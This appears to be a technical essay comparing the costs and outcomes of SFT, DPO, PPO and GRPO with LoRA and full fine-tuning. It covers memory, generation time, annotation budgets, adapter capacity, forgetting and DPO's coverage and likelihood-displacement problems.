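The table leaves out two large items. One is activations, the intermediate results that the software saves during the forward pass to compute gradients. They grow with the number and length of the responses in a batch. Every preference pair has two responses, so DPO needs roughly twice the activation memory of SFT for the same number of examples.

Only methods that generate text during training need a generation cache. The model stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole response for each new one. With 32 layers and vectors of 4096 numbers at 2 bytes each, that is about 0.5 MB per token. A GRPO batch of 4 prompts with 16 responses each, at 1,000 tokens per response, would need a 34 GB cache, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Many newer models use an attention design that needs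 a smaller cache. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, needs a quarter as much memory per token.

In Santacroce and colleagues' experiments, LoRA-based PPO with separate models took 68.0 GB per GPU, including 12.5 GB of activations at a batch size of one. For full fine-tuning they estimate 220 GB, of which 101.3 GB is activations. They extrapolated this from runs on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, because full PPO on Llama 7B did not fit on their eight 80 GB A100s. They put the models' share at 111.8 GB per GPU. This is well below the 252 GB in the table because each GPU held only an eighth of the optimiser's data. Splitting the optimiser's data the same way in the arithmetic above gives 105 GB.

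### Training time and generation time

With LoRA, the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass, because it skips nearly all the weight gradients. SFT therefore needs about two passes per response. For a pair of responses of similar length, DPO needs six, four through the policy and two through the reference model. DPO should therefore take three times as long as SFT on the same number of examples, and *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* reports almost exactly that ratio (32.6 hours for DPO and 11.0 for SFT). Storing the reference log-probabilities also saves time over multiple epochs. With three epochs, it reduces the total from 18 passes per pair to 14.

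Generating a response is much slower than processing an existing one. A model can process all the tokens of an existing response at once, but it has to generate a new one token by token, and the GPU must read all the weights from its memory for each token. An 80 GB A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds and generating a 1,000-token response takes at least 7 seconds. The GPU can generate many responses in parallel in little more time, but only if their caches fit in memory.

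Saving memory can make PPO faster because it leaves room for larger batches. With separate models, Santacroce and colleagues could fit a batch size of only one per GPU, and each sample took 18.8 seconds, including 17.2 seconds of inference. Hydra-PPO left room for batches of four, which cut the time per sample to 6.5 seconds.

Generation has become a larger problem since then. Lambert notes that reasoning models may write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. At 7 milliseconds per token, one answer takes between 70 seconds and 12 minutes.

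*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM, a library built for generation, generated text 12 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers, a standard training library. However, a separate generation engine normally needs its own copy of the model. That copy takes another 14 GB, which still fits on a 40 GB card next to a shared-base LoRA setup and leaves about 11 GB for activations and the cache.

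### Asynchronous generation

Hardware sits idle when generation and training take turns, which *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) identifies as a basic bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models. The usual remedy is to run the two at the same time on separate GPUs, which means the policy trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested generating and training asynchronously on four A100s, with one card generating responses while the other three trained the model. They used online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy has recently written and a reward model has ranked. Training on responses one update old, they matched the quality of the ordinary procedure about 25% faster with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarisation. The speedup was about 40% for a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B and 68% for a 1-billion-parameter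 model on school maths. In the summarisation tests, only the asynchronous runs generated text with vLLM, and the comparison runs used the slower transformers library, so some of the 25% comes from the change of library rather than from running the two jobs in parallel.

It is less clear how old the responses can be. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' tests, PPO did about as well with two updates per batch of responses as with one, but far worse with 64. Old responses degraded online DPO the least, and degraded larger policies less than smaller ones. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that old data has a negligible effect on quality once the training corrects for its age. But *GAC* (2026) finds asynchronous training substantially more prone to collapse, in experiments with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

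Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* how old data can harm training. The usual correction weights each response by a probability ratio like the one PPO computes for each token. As the current policy drifts from the version that generated the responses, a few responses get very large weights and dominate the update. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens. On a long tool-use task, it performed as well as the ordinary procedure and ran 2.5 times as fast. A delay of one or two updates may be mostly harmless while longer delays need careful correction, which would help reconcile these results, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

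*Periodic Asynchrony* overlaps generation and training but stays strictly on-policy, so it avoids training on old data. But all these designs need separate hardware for generation and training, so a team with one GPU can use only the faster library and larger batches.

### A smaller reward model

The reward model can be smaller than the policy. In full fine-tuning with PPO, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 1-billion-parameter one reduces total memory from 252 GB to 144 GB. Only 12 GB of that saving comes from the reward model itself. The other 96 GB comes from the value network, which starts as a copy of the reward model and so shrinks from 112 GB to 16 GB. With a shared LoRA base, a smaller reward model doesn't save memory, because it can't use the policy's weights and needs memory of its own.

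Using a smaller reward model also saves little time, since scoring a finished response takes one forward pass and writing it takes hundreds. It reduces quality too. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy with reward models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. With the larger reward models, the policy reached the same win rate while drifting less from its starting point.

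### Google's measurements of LoRA-based RLHF

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) is the broadest comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA for RLHF. The researchers trained PaLM 2 models of three sizes, and Gemini Pro for questions about images. They used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, with a value model. Their LoRA approach, which they first called PERL, trained less than 0.2% of the weights.

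For reward models, LoRA cut peak memory to between 43% and 74% of what full fine-tuning used, and training ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. The gains were smaller in the reinforcement learning stage, where LoRA used 74% to 80% of the peak memory and ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The measured time for this stage includes sampling and scoring responses, which LoRA does not speed up.

The memory saving is also far smaller than in the table above, where LoRA with separate models needs 22% of the memory of full PPO. The measured peak includes activations, caches and frozen models, and LoRA doesn't shrink the caches or frozen models. According to the paper, the saving also depends on response length and accelerator type, so a team would need to measure its own setup before assuming that LoRA will cut RLHF's memory by three quarters.

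LoRA came close to full fine-tuning on the larger model, PaLM 2 S, with a win rate of 61.3% against 63.0% on helpfulness and 86.5% against 87% on summaries of Reddit posts. It did better on harmlessness (98.2% against 96.6%) and on controlling a phone interface (86.4% against 81.6%). These LoRA scores use the best rank for each task, which favours LoRA a little. With the rank fixed at 16, the only one that changes much is harmlessness, which falls to 96.4%. The gap on Reddit summaries was much larger for the smallest model, at 31.7% for LoRA against 48.4% for full fine-tuning.

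### Dividing an annotation budget

Human labels usually cost far more than training, so the practical choice is between buying demonstrations for SFT and buying preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using LoRA at rank 32. The runs divided totals of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and DPO, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none going to SFT. The four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school maths.

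Below about 1,000 examples, using the whole budget for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, results improved as the share of preference pairs rose, up to a point. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. Replacing DPO with KTO gave a similar pattern.

Skipping SFT entirely gave worse results, especially in maths. With a budget of 10,000 examples, moving even 10% to SFT improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 15% to 20%. The base model often answered with a single phrase and no reasoning. After DPO alone it wrote longer answers, but they tended to ramble. In one example about the price of a pair of boots, it repeated the same line of arithmetic until the answer ended. Raghavendra and colleagues think that DPO penalises the move to step-by-step answers because they are so unlike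 what the reference model writes. Lowering β, which weakens that penalty, helped slightly. A short SFT stage avoids this problem by giving DPO a reference model that already writes in the right format.

I would put less weight on the result for small budgets.

Some of DPO's poor results with 100 pairs may come from too little training rather than from the method. Two passes through those pairs in batches of 16 make only about 13 updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. The study also did not test PPO, GRPO or models above 10 billion parameters.

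Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the analysis for Llama 3.1 8B on maths and instruction following, varying the price of a demonstration from a fifth of the price of a preference label to ten times as much. Under most of these prices, the best plan was still a little SFT followed by mostly preference data. More SFT was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels.

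### Labels written by a language model

Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o prices of $0.0023 for each maths solution and $0.0011 for each preference label, and they cite $0.67 for a human preference label. With $500, a team can buy about 750 human preference labels, which is within the range where SFT alone did best. The same money buys about 450,000 preference labels from GPT-4o, far more than the largest budget in the study.

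When labels are this cheap, searching for good training settings can cost more than labelling. GPT-4o's labels for 10,000 pairs cost $11. Training on 10,000 maths examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, so a search of 36 one-hour runs would cost $63. (The paper gives the training cost as $0.00001 per example, but the correct figure is $0.000175.)

Cheap labels also make it practical to judge new responses during training. Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation runs each used about 130,000 responses. Having people judge that many would cost about $87,000 at $0.67 each, compared with $143 for GPT-4o. The human cost is a good reason to train a reward model on a smaller set of judgements.

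Whether cheap GPT-4o labels are good enough depends on the task. On GSM8K, models trained on GPT-4o's solutions improved with more data much as models trained on human solutions did. But Raghavendra and colleagues could check the final answers and discard wrong solutions, which isn't possible for most questions about helpfulness or tone. They also warn that GPT-4o's biases may affect both its labels and its judgments of the finished models.

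### Costs by method

The amount of tuning a method needs is harder to estimate than its memory or label requirements. PPO has the most settings to tune, and Santacroce and colleagues describe its performance as highly inconsistent. On questions from Stack Exchange, their PPO models often learned to repeat their answers, and several further attempts did not fix this in the version with separate models.

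The table counts models before any sharing. Every method listed below SFT except ORPO usually starts from a model that has already had SFT, so it needs some demonstrations too. ORPO includes SFT in its own loss.

| Method | Models in memory | Generation during training | Data required | Main settings to tune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 1 trained | None | Prompts with good responses | Learning rate, number of steps |
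| DPO, IPO | 1 trained, 1 frozen (none frozen with stored log-probabilities) | None | Preference pairs | As for SFT, plus β |
| KTO | 1 trained, 1 frozen | None | Responses marked good or bad | As for DPO, plus the weights on good and bad responses |
| SimPO | 1 trained | None | Preference pairs | As for SFT, plus β and the margin γ |
| ORPO | 1 trained | None | Preference pairs | As for SFT, plus λ |
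| GRPO | 1 trained, 2 frozen (fewer with checkable answers or no KL term) | Several responses per prompt | Prompts, plus preference pairs for the reward model or checkable answers | As for SFT, plus KL strength, clipping range, group size, response length and the reward model's settings |
| PPO | 2 trained, 2 frozen | At least one response per prompt | Prompts, plus preference pairs for the reward model | As for SFT, plus KL strength, clipping range, updates per batch, response length, and the settings of the value network and reward model |

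## What low-rank adapters change

LoRA reduces the memory that every alignment method needs, but it may affect the quality of some methods more than others. If small adapters limit SFT more than PPO or DPO, comparisons that use adapters will favour PPO and DPO for a reason that disappears under full fine-tuning.

### How much a training example can teach

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a reason to expect such a difference. In SFT, the model learns to predict every token of a response, so longer responses supply more information. Language-model datasets usually have a loss of around 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token, so a 1,000-token response carries up to about 1,000 bits.

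PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE are policy-gradient methods, which sample a response from the policy and change its probability in proportion to its advantage. Because the policy generated the response, the only new information is the reward. If the reward only indicates whether the response is right or wrong, it provides at most one bit of information, regardless of the response's length.

The update is A × ∇log π_θ(y|x), where A is the advantage. Given the training history so far, only A provides information about the unknown reward function. If A can take B different values, each response therefore provides at most log₂ B bits of information about that function.

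In one of Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, the model answered about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as much as the experiment could supply. With SFT, 6,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would fill the same adapter.

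These figures are rough. The estimate of 2 bits per weight comes from long training on synthetic data, and the loss per token measures the information needed to memorise a dataset, which is more than a model needs to generalise from it. Thinking Machines also cautions that the limit of about one bit per response may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Responses can also provide less than that, since a problem whose sampled answers are all wrong provides no information.

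### Results from rank 1 to rank 512

Thinking Machines tested the argument on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate for each condition. For SFT, high-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. This test used Llama 3.1 8B because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A further experiment trained Qwen3 8B on a larger, harder set of problems, and the learning curves were again nearly identical for full fine-tuning and adapters of different sizes. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication on Qwen3 4B, also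 found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning for SFT and reinforcement learning when data were limited.

Baseten (2025), an AI infrastructure company, found the capacity limit in an ordinary SFT task, writing clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. The examples had about 1,000 output tokens each, or 30 million in total. By the estimate above, a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B could store 24 million bits at rank 4 and 48 million at rank 8. The estimate matches the observed limit this closely partly by luck, because the bits per token and bits per weight are both rough figures and capacity depends on the size of the model.

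Results also depend on which matrices have adapters. Li and colleagues note that the original version of LoRA adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer. Thinking Machines got better results from adapting the MLP matrices, which hold most of a layer's weights. An attention-only adapter at rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion trained weights. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* adapts only attention matrices, so all four of its methods may learn more slowly than they would with adapters on the MLP matrices too.

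Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some of the SFT tests, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, though, so the difference may matter little in practice.

A higher rank takes little extra compute. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, LoRA uses 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning per training pass at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, according to Thinking Machines' formula.

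### LoRA needs a higher learning rate

Thinking Machines searched for the best SFT learning rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models, and estimated that it is 9.8 times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. The ratio was also about ten in reinforcement learning, and mlsquare found about the same. For runs shorter than roughly 100 steps, the best ratio may be closer to 15, but the evidence is anecdotal.

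Short runs need a higher learning rate because B starts at zero. While B is small, changes to A hardly affect the product BA, so the adapter learns slowly at first. The factor of ten has no good explanation yet. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4096 and an α of 32.

A study that uses the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters can make an adapter look inferior when it is only undertrained. Suppose full fine-tuning works best at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. An adapter needs about ten times that rate, so it would be undertrained at the same setting. Training both at 5 × 10⁻⁶ would suit the adapter but could make full fine-tuning unstable.

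The same problem can distort comparisons between alignment methods. Preference datasets are often small, and very short DPO runs, such as Raghavendra and colleagues' runs on 100 pairs, probably need an especially high learning rate. Thinking Machines didn't test DPO, so the factor of ten is only a starting point for tuning DPO's learning rate.

Rank has less effect on the best learning rate if α stays fixed. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and the factor 1/r turns the sum into an average, so the first update has the same expected size at any rank. In Thinking Machines' SFT runs, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. It was lower for rank 1, and mlsquare also found lower best rates at lower ranks. *PoLoRA* (2026), which proposes a new optimiser for LoRA, reports that the best rate for Adam shifts with rank on a 1-billion-parameter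 Llama model. A team that changes the rank a lot should therefore recheck the learning rate.

### What the argument implies for preference pairs

A preference label records which of two responses was preferred, so it carries at most one bit. But the DPO gradient has a term for every token in both responses. If the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SFT on the chosen response supplies up to about 40 bits, while DPO combines 140 token gradients to learn from one label.

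The policy-gradient argument partly carries over to DPO. Given the two responses and the current weights, the label only determines which response the update favours and how strongly, so the update carries at most one bit about what people prefer. Fitting the labels on 10,000 pairs, including any mistaken ones, requires at most 10,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter can store far more.

A very low rank is less certain to be enough for DPO in practice. DPO trains on an offline dataset, whose responses may have wording, format and facts that are new to the policy, unlike the responses that PPO samples. DPO can fit the labels without reproducing this text, but its gradient changes the probability of every token, and gradient descent may not find the simplest change that works. ORPO's SFT term also requires the adapter to learn the text of the chosen responses.

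When the dataset is small, the learning rate is more likely to cause problems than adapter capacity, which is unlikely to matter much for any of these methods. SFT on 10,000 responses of 300 tokens supplies at most about 3 million bits, which by the same estimate would fit even in a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Direct tests of DPO across ranks are hard to find. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) comes close, but it trains sentence-T5-XL, a model that turns text into vectors, with the Bradley-Terry loss on 750 examples. Average test accuracy rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64. The paper attributes the fall to having more free weights than the data could constrain. However, α was always three times the rank, which cancels the 1/r scaling, and the other settings stayed the same. The first update was therefore about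 four times as large at rank 64 as at rank 16, so too high an effective learning rate could also explain the fall. Each rank had only one seed.

### PPO with a rank-8 adapter

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) reports an early test of LoRA for RLHF. The researchers ran PPO on LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, using two 80 GB A100s instead of the eight that full fine-tuning needed. A pool of language-model judges compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The LoRA model had a win rate of 47.5%, compared with 46.7% for a published PPO model with full fine-tuning and 37.0% for the SFT model that both started from.

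The 0.8-point difference is not good evidence that LoRA is better, because the LoRA result is an average of three runs after 100 steps, while the fully fine-tuned result comes from a single published model trained for the equivalent of 40 steps. The comparison does suggest that a small adapter didn't seriously hinder PPO. Lowering α from 64 to 1 reduced performance by about 6 points, far more than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

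### Training 13 weights

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents TinyLoRA, a method that uses adapters much smaller than rank-1 adapters. TinyLoRA decomposes each frozen matrix into directions ordered by importance and keeps the top two. Fixed random matrices mix these directions, and training adjusts only a short vector that sets how much of each random matrix to use. Layers can share this vector, so the smallest adapter is a single number.

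Training a 13-weight adapter with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training a 120-weight adapter raised it to 95%. With SFT, adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. The researchers tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged the results over three seeds, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

The 13 weights occupy 208 bits. The run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three epochs, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the model needed to store. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

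The measured gain depends on the setup. Under a different training and evaluation framework, with harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained weights. Its average across six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to reach the same performance. All the tests used maths problems with checkable answers, so they don't show that such small adapters can learn from human preferences.

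SFT and GRPO also trained on different text, with SFT using the dataset's solutions and GRPO using the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently if trained on the model's own outputs. Two distillation studies support the idea that the source of the text matters. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter learned to match the token probabilities of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Using only 100 problems, it matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500.

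In the second study, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained TinyLoRA models on the models' own responses while a stronger teacher scored every token. On maths, training rewards were about 10% higher than with direct reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. This kind of scoring supplies information at every token instead of once per response, as Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *SRPO*. The result suggests that a large amount of information is not enough to overwhelm a tiny adapter, since the method would then have done worse than reinforcement learning. How much the model has to change seems to matter more than the number of bits in the training signal.

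### Other adapter designs for reinforcement learning

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to LoRA. It tested more than a dozen ways of training few weights, using a variant of GRPO on maths. The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which *Tina* (2025) had already trained using LoRA and reinforcement learning. Across six benchmarks, the model averaged 40.5% before training, 42.5% with standard LoRA, 44.9% with full fine-tuning and 46.6% with DoRA, which trains the magnitude of each weight matrix separately and applies the low-rank update to its direction. The paper also concluded that rank-1 adapters limit reasoning too much, which contradicts Thinking Machines.

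All the methods in the main comparison used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, so the results don't show what each could do at its best. The rate came from earlier LoRA work, so it may have suited LoRA better than full fine-tuning. The table's averages also don't match its individual benchmark scores. The plain mean of those scores is 36.6% for both LoRA and the untrained model, 38.8% for full fine-tuning, and 40.6% for DoRA. DoRA still comes out ahead, and a team could reasonably include it in a search. But for rank 1, I would trust the Thinking Machines result more, because it used the best learning rate for each rank.

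PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the most important directions of the frozen matrix instead of from random values, collapsed to an average of 0.2%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also found that it had no advantage over LoRA in reinforcement learning and often collapsed at the higher learning rates that adapters need. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights outside those directions, while PiSSA forces updates into them. An adapter design that works well for SFT may therefore be a poor choice for PPO or GRPO.

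### Forgetting with adapters

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities, and LoRA may limit this damage because it changes the weights in only a few directions. Biderman and colleagues tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) by training models on code and maths and then measuring how well they kept their earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the model scored 0.414 on those earlier abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter. Lower ranks forgot less, and after training on maths, a rank-256 adapter scored 0.567, only slightly above the 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

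*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less simply because it learns less. But in a test on RoBERTa, a small language model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at large learning rates, and adapters need higher learning rates to learn well. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA, and recovered about 4 percentage points by adding a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier abilities.

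The training method may matter at least as much as the adapter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and older abilities. GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on older benchmarks, even without a KL penalty, while SFT forgot substantially more.

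Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. They attribute GRPO's advantage to on-policy training, since a model that trains on its own responses tends to find solutions close to the original model. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels that minimized the KL divergence. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

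Another group instead attributes the advantage to negative examples. DPO is offline but uses negative examples, in the form of rejected responses. Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and offline objectives, with and without negative examples, and found that the on-policy ones preserved earlier abilities better. This suggests that rejected responses wouldn't make DPO preserve earlier abilities as well as GRPO does, although DPO's reference model might help.

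### Whether an adapter can replace the KL penalty

Sun and colleagues proposed that LoRA limits drift enough to make the KL penalty unnecessary. Removing the penalty from their PPO runs did not reduce the win rate, which was 48.2% without it and 47.5% with it. But by step 180, the KL divergence from the reference model was about six times as large as with the standard penalty, so the adapter alone did not keep the policy close to that model. Across their runs, win rates were highest at moderate divergence and fell when the policy drifted further.

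They also checked the facts in short biographies written by the models. The SFT model got 39.7% of its facts right, PPO with full fine-tuning 34.5%, and PPO with LoRA 39.4%. Without the penalty, PPO with LoRA still got 38.4% right and wrote nearly as many facts per biography as the fully fine-tuned model. This is some evidence that LoRA protects factual accuracy. But they lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without the penalty, so they couldn't tell whether the adapter was why removing the penalty did so little harm.

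A low-rank adapter can't be relied on to keep weight changes small. The rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move in those directions, so even a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large.

The maths experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues worked without a KL penalty, but their rewards came from checkable answers. In RLHF, the penalty also helps keep the reward model's scores reliable, which an adapter does not guarantee. When the trained model and the reference model share a base under LoRA, removing the penalty saves little more than one forward pass per response.

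### What four-bit storage adds

QLoRA compresses only the frozen weights, so it doesn't reduce the adapter's capacity. Storing those weights in four bits rounds them, which changes the starting model slightly. In DPO with a shared base, the policy and the reference model have the same rounding errors, so the margin still starts at zero. The rounding could still affect what the model learns. A fair test has to train the same method with and without four-bit storage, as *A Deep Dive* does.

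With PPO and GRPO, if a separate generation engine uses the original 16-bit weights while training uses the four-bit version, the responses come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. Morris and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because they merged the adapter into the weights for generation but kept it separate for training, and they corrected for the difference by reweighting the responses. SFT and standard DPO avoid the problem during training because they use fixed responses. But with any method, merging a QLoRA adapter into the 16-bit weights after training produces a slightly different model from the one that was trained.

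## Why the same preferences can produce different models

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the preference data determine every relevant comparison, the models can represent the correct solution, and training continues until it reaches that solution. A small budget makes all of these conditions harder to meet, and which method does worse depends on which condition fails.

### A response missing from the data

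Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.5. The data contain one preference pair for this prompt, with A chosen and B rejected. C doesn't appear. The table shows the DPO loss at β = 1 for the reference model and two possible policies, P and Q:

| Model | A | B | C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
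| Reference | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| P | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.41 | −1.10 | 0.201 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | −2.30 | −5.70 | 0.033 |

P is the kind of model the developers wanted, with A more likely and B less likely than before. But Q has a much lower loss, because it makes B 300 times less likely and A only 10 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the ratio of those changes. Q's loss is also lower at β = 0.1 (0.54 against 0.62 for P). Nearly all of Q's probability has gone to C, which nobody has judged.

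In RLHF, the policy generates C half the time at the start of training, so the reward model has to score it. Suppose the reward model gives A 2 points and B 0. With β = 1, the best policy then depends on its score for C:

| Score for C | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

All three policies have a DPO loss of 0.127, so training with DPO on this pair does not favor any of them. RLHF does favor one, but how good that policy is depends on how accurately the reward model scores C. If the reward model wrongly gives C 4 points, RLHF produces a policy much like Q.

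The DPO loss permits Q, but gradient descent may not reach it. If the model stored a separate score for each response, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. When the margin reached 2, the policy would match the middle row above, as if C were worth 1 point. In a real language model, all responses share the same weights, so an update that lowers B can lower A as well.

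### What the coverage theorems guarantee

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that missing responses are a bigger problem for DPO than for RLHF. Their proof also uses three responses, but the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each of the other two. Each then has about 90% of the probability it should have, and the remaining 10% goes to the third response. The reward is almost right on the data, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy can produce a response that the reference model never does.

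Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite. The theorems measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Let C_max be the largest possible ratio for any policy and response, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. DPO then falls short of the best policy by at most an amount on the order of C_max√ε. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 10^(−26), the ratio can reach 10^26, which makes the bound useless.

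RLHF has the same kind of bound, but the maximum ratio is taken only over policies near the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most 2R. The best policy's KL penalty is therefore at most 2R, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because with scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the limit on KL divergence is 100. Song and colleagues also point out that even when the KL divergence is modest, the probability ratio for a single response can be exponentially large. The result also depends on bounded scores, which developers can enforce by clipping. If a reward model could give an unlimited score to a response missing from the data, RLHF would fail as badly as DPO. Raheja and Pochhi summarise the theorem as showing that PPO needs data covering only the optimal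 policy, but Song and colleagues don't prove this and conjecture that such coverage is not enough.

They also measured how far DPO drifts in practice, training Pythia models with LoRA to summarise Reddit posts. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 44.9 at 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 at 2.8 billion. They then added a KL penalty computed on responses the policy generated during training, and called this method HyPO. HyPO reduced the divergence to 27.1 and 49.0, and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% on the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% on the larger one, averaged over three seeds.

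HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the new responses, only the time to generate them. Its win rate was still below published PPO results, so DPO's drift probably explains only part of the gap. These runs also add to the evidence that an adapter doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the probability of the chosen responses falls while the training loss improves. They trace it to how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with h. For a pair of one-token responses, DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

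A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2 on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The update moves h by (−1) − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. This changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score for "Yes" rises. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", two such steps leave it with 13% on "No" and 86% on "Yes".

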